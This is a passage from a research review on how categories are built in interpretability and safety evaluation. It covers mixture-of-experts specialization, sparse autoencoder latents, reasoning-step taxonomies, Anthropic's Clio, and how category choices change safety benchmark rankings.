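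$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts have some thematic coherence but cover many separate topics. One expert, for example, responded both to "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and to "spices and herbs".

The count of 11 clusters is consistent with their view, but also with a more specialized expert. If 9 of an expert's top 20 latents belonged to one cluster and the other 11 were scattered at random, the expert would occupy about 10.8 clusters on average. With 8 in one cluster and 12 scattered, the average would be about 11.5. So the typical expert could have one main theme that covers about 40% of its top latents, with the rest scattered across other topics. Counting clusters can't distinguish this from eleven small topics of similar size, but measuring the share of latents in the largest cluster could.

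The count also depends on how finely the team divided the descriptions. Randomly scattered latents would occupy 8.8 clusters if there were 10 instead of 50, and 19.8 if there were 1,000. With 1,000 clusters, even a true Java expert would probably occupy more than one, since some of its latents would concern import statements and others databases. It is therefore more informative to compare the count with the random value than with 1.

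### Java experts and odd pairings

Zhuo and colleagues object to counting the tokens routed to an expert by source. People choose the sources, which are usually few and broad. Every token in a document gets the same label, so the story in a math word problem counts as math. Counting also ignores how much the expert contributes to the output, because the router can select an expert but give it very little weight.

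They avoided these problems by training a sparse autoencoder on the output of a layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so the activation of each active latent divides exactly among the experts:

$$f_i = \sum_j g_j\,(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j) + b_i$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_j$ is the output of expert $j$, $g_j$ is its routing weight, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are the autoencoder's weights and constant for latent $i$. The team averaged the positive contributions over 1.5 billion tokens and counted an expert as dominating a latent if the expert supplied at least 20% of the total. An equal split would give each expert less than 1%.

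In layer 30 of the model's 48 layers, 62% of the latents had a single dominant expert, and most of the rest had two. The routing weights alone don't explain this concentration, because the most important expert supplied 51% of a latent's activation on average, while the highest routing weight averaged only 23%. Different experts also dominated largely different latents, and about 40% of expert pairs had none in common.

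A language model then described up to 2,000 latents for each expert and judged whether each description fit a theme. The table shows the results for four experts.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its latents | Share among other experts' latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

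Java is about 46 times as common among expert 50's latents as among the others. A list with only "code" would have put experts 50 and 57 in the same class. But these shares count latents instead of tokens, and the number of latents for a topic depends partly on the size of the dictionary. The autoencoder also did not reproduce about a quarter of the variance in this layer's output, so some of what the experts do is missing from these counts.

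The four experts are also unusually clear examples. Zhuo and colleagues publish a label for all 128 experts, and at least a dozen labels combine themes with no obvious connection. Expert 72 is labeled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", expert 111 "Python competitive programming and Star Wars", and expert 3 "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". These look a lot like the expert for preprocessor directives and spices in the study by Lasy and colleagues.

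The labels probably make the experts look more coherent than they are. The instructions limited each label to nine words and told the language model it didn't have to cover the many less frequent words. For their descriptions, Lasy and colleagues told the model to keep distinct cases separate and gave it evidence from 45 latents. An expert with one main theme and several minor ones would get a short, coherent label under the first instructions and a long list under the second.

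Zhuo and colleagues then had the language model sort the 128 labels into groups, and it returned eleven. That number partly reflects their instructions, which asked for between 6 and 13 groups and suggested about ten. More importantly, three of the groups, containing 36 experts, cover text formatting, features of language, and names and identifiers, which aren't subjects. A list of subjects would have scattered these experts or missed their specialty.

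Expert 10 is labeled "refusal constructions and safety request framing". The language model put it in a group called "safety and advice", along with experts for recipes, household tips and software instructions. The grouping was based only on the short labels, so it doesn't show that Qwen treats refusing as a kind of advice. But expert 10 would be a good candidate for a refusal specialist found without searching for refusal. The next step would be to disable it and see whether Qwen still refuses. Zhuo and colleagues did not run this kind of test on any expert.

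### From 10 clusters to 5,000

Herbst and colleagues grouped the words in the model's vocabulary at five levels of detail, into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 clusters. They based the clusters on the vectors the model uses to turn its final activation into a prediction. A typical cluster covers a broad topic such as biology when there are few clusters, but might cover bees and honey when there are many.

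They then compared the tokens an expert received, $P$, with the tokens the whole layer received, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical and approaches 1 when they have almost nothing in common:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \log_2\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \log_2\frac{Q_c}{M_c}, \qquad M = \frac{P + Q}{2}$$

Herbst and colleagues did the same for the tokens that each expert made more likely as the next word. In OLMoE's late layers, these scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. They conclude that experts are "fine-grained task experts" rather than broad domain specialists. One expert, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics.

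Some increase was almost guaranteed, because splitting a category can never lower this score. The invented Java expert scores 0.07 if the categories are "code" and "everything else". If "code" is split into "Java" and "other code", the same expert scores 0.31, although its behavior hasn't changed. The researchers compared each expert with a simulated one that received random tokens, but this comparison only corrects for noise in small samples.

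However, finer clusters wouldn't raise the score if experts differed only in their broad topics. An expert that handled all kinds of biology in the usual proportions, for example, would score the same. The large increase is therefore evidence that experts differ within broad topics. Broad topics may still matter, because a fine specialty will usually belong to one of them. Zhuo and colleagues add that the method can only pick the best of five preset levels, and it's possible that none of these matches the divisions the model uses.

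Herbst and colleagues also tested their descriptions on new text. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote sentences containing a word that should activate the expert and a word that the expert should then promote. In the phrase "the elephant in the room", for example, "the" should activate an idiom expert that promotes "room". In most cases, the expert was one of the top eight contributors to the expected word. But the router selects only eight experts per token, so being selected is usually enough to put an expert in the top eight.

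The control is less convincing. The router didn't select an expert for sentences written for other experts in 80% of cases, but it selects only 8 of 64 experts for each token, so it would leave out a randomly chosen expert 87.5% of the time. The router's selection of experts for their own sentences is the useful result, because it would rarely happen by chance.

### Domains in the neurons of mixed experts

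Zhou and colleagues suggest that experts may be the wrong unit for this question. They scored each neuron in a layer by how much it contributed to the output, taking into account its activation, its output weights and its expert's routing weight. They did this for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and kept the top 6.25% of neurons for each.

With new documents from the same domain, 58% to 74% of the top neurons were the same, depending on the model. Between domains, the overlap was 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% for random sets. Some of the overlap within a domain could arise because the router sends that domain's documents to the same experts. To check, the team calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed the same number of neurons but its neurons were picked at random. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the documents also activated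 the same neurons within each expert.

The neurons could also be divided by task format. For every domain except code, the team had both multiple-choice questions and tasks that required a written answer. Within a domain, the top neurons for the two formats overlapped by only 35%, averaged over several cutoffs. The top neurons for different documents in the same format overlapped by 61% for written answers and 67% for multiple-choice questions. A team that labeled tasks only by domain could therefore find "medicine neurons" that are partly specific to the task format.

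Zhou and colleagues next asked which experts contained these neurons. They took the neurons that were in the top set for exactly one domain and computed a version of enrichment, dividing a domain's share of these neurons within an expert by its share in the whole layer. For a typical domain, 13% to 23% of experts were significantly enriched, and they held 66% to 83% of its exclusive neurons. The router also sent these experts a larger share of their own domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens. The difference was 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B but under 4 points in an older model, Qwen1.5-MoE.

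The experts were still mixed, and only 28% to 40% of a domain's top neurons were exclusive, meaning they were in no other group's top set. That figure depends heavily on the list. A neuron that responds to the Latin names of organs could be exclusive to medicine when the alternatives are chat, math, Chinese and code. If the team added biology, the neuron might become shared without any change in the model.

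### Where the studies disagree

On broad domains, the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lasy and colleagues found that most experts had no strong preference for a text source, while Zhou and colleagues found that a minority of experts clearly preferred a domain. Both can be true of one model, because a plot of all experts mostly shows the majority. The studies also used different labels. Lasy and colleagues used the Pile's sources, which include several mixtures of general web text, while Zhou and colleagues used chat, medicine and Chinese, which are easy to tell apart.

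Lasy and colleagues study what makes the router select an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues study what the expert adds to the output. An expert could be selected for many reasons but usually have the same effect, or be selected for one reason and have many effects. Their models differ too. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in a layer, compared with 32 in gpt-oss-20b and 64 in OLMoE. With more experts, each one can cover fewer topics, so Qwen's may really be narrower. Running both methods on the same layer of one model would help separate these explanations.

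Two of the teams studied the same model, OLMoE, but disagree about whether a short description can capture what an expert does. Herbst and colleagues gave a language model one-sentence descriptions of the experts and asked it to recognize passages that activated each one. Most experts scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Lasy and colleagues used the same method to write descriptions but ran their own test, and the average score was 0.31. For 19% of the experts, the description was so narrow that it scored zero.

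Herbst and colleagues' test used ten passages in which the expert had its largest effects and ten in which other experts were active. Lasy and colleagues' test used 15 passages in which the router had selected the expert at all and 85 in which it hadn't, and they told the judge to be stricter. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67 on the first test and 0.26 on the second, so both sets of results are closer to guessing than they look. On the second test, Lasy and colleagues' own longer descriptions scored 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b.

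A short description therefore seems to fit an expert's strongest activations much better than its typical ones. A similar illusion occurred in BERT, where the top ten sentences suggested a simple meaning that other text didn't support. Zhuo and colleagues reduced this problem when describing latents. They mixed random examples with the strongest ones because the strongest were often nearly identical, but they then summarized each expert in nine words.

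The difference matters most for safety when developers want to switch an expert off. Lasy and colleagues cite a study in which disabling a few experts reliably turned a model's refusals on or off. They point out that this result shows that the experts take part in refusing, but not that they do nothing else. If a "refusal expert" resembles the one for algorithms and fitness, disabling it could damage an unrelated ability, and a test of only harmful and harmless requests would not reveal the damage.

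## Categories derived from data: how they are built and what choices remain

Zhuo and colleagues could find a Java expert because they took their categories from a sparse autoencoder instead of a list of text sources. Researchers can also derive a whole taxonomy from data, such as a model's activations, its conversations or published brain scans. This can reveal categories that nobody would have thought to list, but people still choose the data, the number of groups and how to test whether the groups are good.

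### Building a list of reasoning steps

The list of reasoning steps by Venhoff and colleagues is a good example because they published their prompts, scores and categories. They studied nine thinking models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering. Four learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers, and four by distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. The ninth had both kinds of training.

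Each category is one latent in a small sparse autoencoder trained on activations averaged over each sentence. The 430,122 sentences came from the models' answers to 12,102 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. The team trained autoencoders at six layers, with 5 to 50 latents in steps of 5, and allowed at most three active latents per sentence. OpenAI's o4-mini named the categories, and a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the resulting lists.

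Each thinking model had 60 candidate category lists, one for each combination of six layers and ten sizes, all derived from the same reasoning. The grader's scores determined which list was chosen.

The final score is the average of the consistency, completeness and independence scores. For consistency, the grader uses a category's description to classify sentences as belonging to it or not, and the score is the average F1. For completeness, the grader rates how well sentences fit the categories the autoencoder assigned them. For independence, it rates how similar each pair of categories is, and the score is the share of pairs rated mostly distinct.

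Scores rose with the number of categories and began to level off at 10 to 20. For some models they leveled off earlier, and the final lists have 5 to 15 categories.

Part of the rise may come from the length of the list alone, because a longer list can get a higher independence score without being any less redundant. Suppose every category has one near-duplicate. In a list of 10, 5 of the 45 pairs are near-duplicates, so the score is 0.89. In a list of 50, 25 of the 1,225 pairs are near-duplicates, so the score is 0.98.

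The published lists contain near-duplicates. The list for the largest model trained by reinforcement learning includes both "Numeric Calculation Steps" and "Performing Calculations". These were the two most used categories on that list when the team later steered a model through school math problems.

Venhoff and colleagues first tried to measure how independent the categories were by computing the cosine similarity between their autoencoder vectors. The cosines were close to 1.0 in every configuration, which didn't help to choose between lists, so the team had a language model compare the category descriptions instead. One likely reason for the high cosines is that all sentence averages share a large component, as in the made-up example of eleven refusal directions. The small differences between the vectors could still be important, but the evidence that the categories are independent comes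 only from their descriptions.

### Do the names fit?

To check the names, a person labeled the 15 categories of one model, ORZ-7B, without seeing o4-mini's labels. Eight labels matched exactly, six matched partly and one didn't match. Venhoff and colleagues count the partial matches as agreement, and so report agreement on 14 of 15.

When the labels only partly matched, the person tended to describe the subject of the sentences, and o4-mini described their role in the reasoning. For one category, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" and the model wrote "Applying Known Formulas". The team regards the model's labels as better because they capture the reasoning function. But the prompt asked o4-mini for the "precise cognitive function" of the sentences, so it would probably have found a function in any group. The prompt template also had room for five example categories, which could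 steer the names further.

Some categories look more like topics than functions. The list for the smallest model, ORZ-0.5B, includes "Legal Findings and Conclusions", which its description limits to statements of a legal decision. In the published example sentence, a buyer sues a seller and the seller asks an attorney for advice. The sentence contains no finding or conclusion, so the latent may respond to legal text in general. This category probably would not have appeared if the data had contained only math problems, without the legal questions in MMLU-Pro. Conversations about relationships might have produced several categories that are missing here.

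The grader's agreement with people on the three scores was only 0.45 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect, though it was much higher for well-defined categories. So a different grader could have scored another of the 60 lists highest.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model

As a harder test, Venhoff and colleagues then asked whether the categories could help turn a base model, which has had no training in reasoning, into something like the thinking model built from it.

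They first had the base model read the thinking model's solutions and marked each place where the base model would have predicted a different next token. They used the autoencoder to assign a category to each of these places. For each category, they trained a vector that made the thinking model's token more likely when added to the base model's activations. A small network set the strength of the vector.

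To test the vectors, they had the base model solve new math problems. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the autoencoder picked a category from the thinking model's activations, and the team added that category's vector to the base model. They measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy of steered base model} - \text{accuracy of base model}}{\text{accuracy of thinking model} - \text{accuracy of base model}}$$

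For example, Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5% of a set of school math problems without steering and 95.5% with it. The thinking model built from it solved 97.2%, so steering closed about 94% of the gap.

Average recovery was about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper gives about 11% for the distilled models, although its results for all three benchmarks average closer to 8%. The team concludes that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new steps. They acknowledge that their vector training may also have worked less well for distilled models.

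The test gives some evidence that the categories capture real differences, because choosing the correct category matters once the vectors exist. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, full recovery was about 77%, and adding the vector for a randomly chosen category reduced it to 20–28%. Random vectors made the base model perform worse than no steering did.

But this doesn't show that these are the right categories. The team trained each vector on the places in its own category, so using it elsewhere would hurt under almost any sensible grouping. They didn't train new vectors for a different list in any of the control tests. Other researchers have proposed four reasoning behaviors: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. Vectors trained for those four might have recovered just as much, and so might a single vector for all disagreements.

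The low recovery for distilled models isn't evidence against their categories either, since their lists scored about as well as the others. In one of these models, though, two categories accounted for practically all the steering. On one benchmark, "Problem Restatement" made up 82% and "Metacognitive Markers" 17%, so the test hardly involved the rest of that list.

### Splitting and absorption

Most sparse autoencoders have thousands of latents instead of 15, which creates two further problems for anyone who treats each latent as a category. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied both problems using the question of which letter a word starts with, which has a known answer.

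The first problem is splitting, in which several latents divide up one category. An autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". Splitting is fairly harmless if researchers notice it, but it means they can't tell how many kinds of a behavior a model distinguishes by counting the latents for that behavior.

Splitting can occur even when the data has no finer structure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on artificial data with only two clusters. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed entries did better on the training objective than the best dictionary with two entries.

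Absorption is harder to notice, because a latent for a general category fails to activate on some examples that clearly belong to it. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that activated on most words starting with "s" but not on "short". The autoencoder had a separate latent for "short", whose vector included a little of the "starts with S" direction and so supplied the first-letter information in place of the general latent. Ablating the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect once the team removed the "starts with S" part of its vector.

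The training objective rewards this. Suppose the activation for "short" is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ means "starts with S", $\mathbf{h}$ means "short", and both are perpendicular vectors of length 1. An autoencoder can rewrite this activation perfectly in two ways:

$$\underbrace{1\cdot\mathbf{s} + 1\cdot\mathbf{h}}_{\text{two latents, penalty } 2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{h}}{\sqrt{2}}}_{\text{one latent, penalty } \sqrt{2}\,\approx\,1.4}$$

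The penalty is the total activation of the latents, so training favors the single latent, and the general latent need not activate on "short".

Behavior categories often form a hierarchy. For example, every refusal to write malware is also a refusal. An autoencoder could learn a general refusal latent that doesn't activate on malware refusals because a more specific latent activates instead. The general latent's top examples would make it look like a reliable refusal detector, but a monitor based on it would miss every refusal to write malware.

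Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It is uncertain how common absorption is for behaviors like refusal. Shi and colleagues point out that the tests on language models covered only first letters, and that the measured rates depend on three thresholds the researchers set by hand.

### No canonical list of latents

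In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dictionary brings researchers closer to a model's true categories. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test whether smaller autoencoders miss information, researchers added latents to them from larger autoencoders trained on the same activations. Some of the added latents duplicated what the smaller autoencoder already had, but others made its output more accurate, so it had been missing information.

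Researchers tested whether an autoencoder's latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary entries of the first. The second autoencoder often split a latent into parts that people could interpret. For example, it split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". It had 2,304 latents and explained about 55% of the variance in the 49,152 dictionary entries.

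A larger dictionary adds missing features, but it also combines features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every colored shape with six latents, one for each color and each shape. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary needs only one active latent per object instead of two, so training favors it.

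The same could happen with refusals. If a model refused for three reasons across five topics, a small dictionary could cover them with eight latents, one for each reason and each topic, and a larger one could use fifteen, one for each combination. A team using the small dictionary would then report a latent for "refuses because it is illegal", while a team using the larger one on the same model would report a latent for "refuses malware because it is illegal".

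Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and recommend trying several sizes for each task. Their tests don't rule out canonical units, because they broke the autoencoder's dictionary into pieces without checking which pieces the language model itself uses. Another method might still find units that are basic to the model's computation.

### Agreement between training runs

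Two autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different latents if their training starts from different random weights. A number called the seed determines these starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and paired each latent in one run with its best match in another. They counted a pair as shared if the two latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the weights that detect the latent and the weights that write it back.

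For an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. Small dictionaries agree much better:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share matched in another run | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93.3% | Venhoff and colleagues |
| 3,072 | 94% | Leask and colleagues |
| about 33,000 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| about 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

The teams used different models, and Leask and colleagues used a looser matching rule, so the pattern is less neat than it looks in the table. But Paulo and Belrose also varied dictionary size within one small model and found less agreement in larger dictionaries. Agreement also depended on the type of autoencoder and increased with longer training.

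Some of the latents that appeared in only one run were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would activate. A team using the other seed would have found no close counterpart and had no reason to suspect that one was missing. After nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any other run.

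Venhoff and colleagues retrained the autoencoder for one of their nine models five times with different random seeds. On average, 14 of its 15 categories had a match in another run, and in the worst comparison 12 did. They conclude that the categories depend more on the model's activations than on the seed.

This may be right, but the test could be too easy. If vectors for different categories within one autoencoder have cosines close to 1.0, as the team found in its earlier check, even mismatched categories could pass a threshold of 0.7. The matched pairs averaged 0.886, lower than expected if every vector were nearly the same, so the two checks may have used different weights. Comparing the matched pairs with deliberately mismatched ones would show whether the test is too easy. Stability also can't show that the categories are the right ones, since an algorithm could produce the same poor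 list every time.

Unstable latents may still contain stable information. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new run. The stable latents accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting text. The unstable ones had little effect individually, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Autoencoders seem to divide that region into different categories each time, much as two people can describe the same floor plan using different pairs of axes.

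Another approach is to keep only the latents that prove useful repeatedly. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents seven times, each time keeping the latents that contributed most to predicting the next token. They ended up with a core of 197, a much more manageable list. However, the runs weren't independent, because they copied part of each selected latent into the next run, which made the same latents more likely to be selected again.

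### Categories from conversations

Developers can also derive categories from what people say to a model. Anthropic built a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to find patterns in millions of conversations without having employees read them.

Clio uses a language model to answer a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. The answers are short and leave out private details. Clio turns them into vectors that represent their meaning and groups similar ones with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters. A language model then names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories to thousands of narrow ones.

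In a million conversations with Claude, the largest broad category was web and mobile app development, which made up over 10% of the conversations. The narrow categories included interpreting dreams and acting as Dungeon Master in a role-playing game, two uses that few researchers would put on a list of uses for an AI assistant.

Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that was producing spam to manipulate search engines, and banned it. Each request may have looked ordinary on its own, but together they formed an obvious cluster. Checking conversations one at a time against a fixed list of harms could have missed the network.

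Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations that a language model had generated from a tidy hierarchy of topics. Clio placed them in the correct broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can recover categories when the conversations were generated from them. Real users, however, may ask for help with unrelated things, such as a poem and a spreadsheet, in the same conversation.

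The opening question determines what kind of taxonomy results. If the question in Clio is about the task, Clio will put a polite refusal and a full answer to the same request in one cluster. A researcher interested in refusals would have to ask how the assistant responded, or use Clio's option to color the existing clusters by their share of refusals. The language model also writes its summaries before the clustering, so any detail they omit can't affect the clusters. In the study of reasoning steps, by contrast, a language model received the groups only after the autoencoder had formed them.

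Clio also discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. This protects privacy, but it could hide a rare and dangerous use. The categories also depend on which conversations are analyzed. Tamkin and colleagues examined two public collections and found many requests for image-generation prompts in one and many attempts to test the model's limits in the other. A taxonomy of what people ask AI based on either collection would look quite different from one based on Claude's users.

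The hierarchy also has no single correct level. The same conversation might count as writing assistance at the top and as help with a dark comedy further down. As with experts and their text sources, the level a researcher chooses can determine whether a pattern is visible, and the spam network would be easy to miss in a chart that showed only "writing".

### Brain function according to experts and data

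Few researchers have tested a data-derived taxonomy directly against expert ones. One of the most thorough comparisons comes from neuroscience. Beam, Potts and colleagues combined the results of 18,155 brain-imaging articles to derive a new set of mental functions (*A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology*, 2021).

One study counted how often each of 1,683 terms, such as "fear" or "face", appeared in articles that reported activity in each of 118 brain structures. It grouped structures that were linked to similar terms, then chose the terms that best represented each group. Its main comparison used six groups, named memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language.

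They compared these with two schemes written by experts. The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) divide mental life into basic functions, such as responses to threats and rewards. The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual (DSM) is psychiatry's standard list of disorders. The team used three criteria:

- Reproducibility is how well the brain locations in an article predict which functions it discusses, and the reverse, in articles that the team had set aside.
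- Modularity is how similar the articles within a category are, compared with articles in different categories.
- Generalizability is how closely single articles resemble the typical pattern for their category.

| Criterion | Data-derived scheme against RDoC | Data-derived scheme against DSM |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Better | Better |
| Modularity | Better | Better with nine categories |
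| Generalizability | No clear gain | Better |

The data-derived scheme did best overall, but its lead was sometimes small. In one test, neural networks predicted brain locations from terms, on a scale where 0.5 was chance and 1 was perfect. The data-derived scheme scored 0.014 to 0.046 higher than RDoC and 0.049 to 0.086 higher than the DSM. The DSM did better than RDoC on modularity, even though RDoC's designers had set out to base their categories on brain systems.

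The comparison also favored the new scheme. Beam and colleagues chose the number of terms in each of its categories to make predictions between terms and brain structures as accurate as possible, which is nearly the same as their measure of reproducibility. For the expert schemes, they chose terms close in meaning to the original definitions. Testing on new articles guards against overfitting but doesn't remove this advantage. Judging the DSM by brain locations is also a little unfair, since psychiatrists wrote it to describe symptoms.

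The new categories differed from the experts', for example in how they handled emotion. RDoC has separate categories for positive and negative emotion. With six data-derived categories, emotion had no category of its own, and its terms were spread among memory, reward and cognition. With eight, the memory category split into memory and emotion. Whether emotion counted as a basic brain function therefore depended on how many categories the team chose. Beam and colleagues say that no number is optimal and that they chose six partly because it was easy to interpret.

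The experts' ideas also remained in the data. Some of the 1,683 terms came from RDoC itself, and most of the articles described experiments that psychologists had designed around existing concepts like memory and attention. When the team repeated the grouping with the terms alone, the result looked more like the expert schemes, so the brain locations did make the categories less like those schemes. But the method could only regroup functions that someone had already studied. Khosla and Kanwisher's team found the brain's response to food by starting from scans that no one had yet described in words.

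## Evaluation scores and personality questionnaires

Most people who compare language models use safety scores or personality profiles rather than activations. Researchers produce these scores and profiles by sorting a model's answers into categories and averaging them. The results also depend on which categories researchers choose, as simple arithmetic can show for safety scores.

### How splitting a category can reverse a ranking

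Suppose a benchmark has two categories, violence and fraud, and scores each model by the percentage of its replies that are safe.

| Model | Violence | Fraud | Average over two categories | Average with violence split in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 80 | 89 | 93.5 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With two categories, B leads by 90 to 89. The designers then divide violence into threats, assault and terrorism, and each model scores the same on all three as it did on violence. A now leads by 93.5 to 90, although neither model's replies have changed.

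An average over categories gives each one the same weight, so violence now makes up three quarters of the score instead of half. If its share is $w$, A is ahead when

$$98w + 80(1-w) > 90, \quad\text{or}\quad w > \tfrac{5}{9}$$

Splitting violence into two categories would have been enough. Splitting fraud into three instead would have left A's score at 84.5 and made B look much safer.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking only if each model scores higher than the other in at least one category. If A had scored higher on both violence and fraud, no weighting of the two could have put B ahead. Real models do score unevenly across categories. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 23 frontier models prepare test cases for safety classifiers, a task that led them to write harmful content, and scored how harmful it was from 0 to 1. Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 on help with jailbreaks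 but 0.35 on copyright. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 on financial scams and 0.47 on dehumanizing content.

### Four benchmarks and their lists

Current benchmarks use category lists of very different lengths. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories. SORRY-Bench has 44 in four groups, HarmProfile has 57 subcategories in 15 categories, and AIR-Bench 2024 has 314 at its finest level. The table shows how much hate speech would count toward a total score if every entry on a list had equal weight.

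| List | Entries for hate speech | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, groups | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| SORRY-Bench, categories | 5 of 44 | 11% |
| AILuminate | 1 of 12 | 8% |
| HarmProfile, categories | 1 of 15 | 7% |
| HarmProfile, subcategories | 3 of 57 | 5% |

Hate speech can therefore count five times as much under one list as under another. The boundaries between categories also differ. For example, HarmProfile has a separate category for harassment and defamation and counts academic dishonesty and spam as fraud.

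Some of these differences come from how the lists were made. AIR-Bench takes its categories from regulatory documents, as *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) notes, so it divides harms as finely as the rules do. Ma and colleagues compared safety standards, company policies and earlier benchmarks, kept the categories that appeared repeatedly, and merged near-duplicates. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it can drop a harm that only one source lists. They also paired each subcategory with a public classifier and asked models for content that matched the classifier's label, so the meaning of "spam" in HarmProfile depends partly on what one classifier detects.

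A longer list of categories can show where a model is weak, but it requires many more prompts. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts, according to *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), or about 18 per category. If a model gives unsafe replies to half of the prompts in one category, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. With ten prompts per category, as in the version of SORRY-Bench that Joad and colleagues used, it is about 16 points. A small difference between models in a single category is therefore weak evidence that one is safer than the other in that category.

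Some researchers have tried to reconcile the lists. *SalamahBench* (2026), a benchmark for Arabic models, adopts the MLCommons categories because they have become a common reference point, but it reports that many organizations still use their own. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine datasets that often used different names for similar violations. It merged their labels into 19 categories and then into 15, partly by joining categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination. The researchers had three language models relabel every example because translating the old labels directly produced too many mismatches.

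A list of categories built from the prompts themselves could be much shorter. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) clustered prompts from several benchmarks by meaning and found six groups, which the benchmarks covered unevenly. But a language model named the groups using an existing taxonomy. The researchers told it to label anything that didn't fit as "Other", and it never used that label, so the named groups may include prompts that belong to none of the usual categories.

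### Do real rankings change?

The direct test would be to rescore the same models under two of these lists. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran a similar test in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, but they varied the prompts and scorers instead of the category lists. They had thirteen open models answer every prompt from five benchmarks once, then graded all the replies with each benchmark's scorer (its judge model, instructions and threshold). All five benchmarks take their categories from companies' usage policies.

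The share of replies judged unsafe depended on the scorer. ForbiddenQuestions' scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, flagged 97% of replies to that benchmark's prompts. JailbreakBench's scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, flagged about 12% of the same replies. Changing the scorer usually moved a model's score more than changing the prompts did, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from only 13 models.

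The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks. Gemma 2 was always one of the three safest, and two models with their refusal behavior removed were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more, and one fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine positions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found the same pattern among six models after changing only the wording of the judge's instructions. On copyright requests, the share of replies judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points across 12 wordings. Copyright requests make up about a quarter of that benchmark, so they alone could move an overall score by about ten points.

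Khan and Hadfield-Menell also asked whether a category label means the same thing in different benchmarks. This is a question of construct validity, the extent to which a score measures the concept it is meant to measure. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test of it in 1959. Measurements of one concept by different methods should agree, and they should agree more than measurements of different concepts by the same method. If two benchmarks both measure fraud, for example, their fraud rankings should be more alike than one benchmark's rankings for fraud and malware.

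| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
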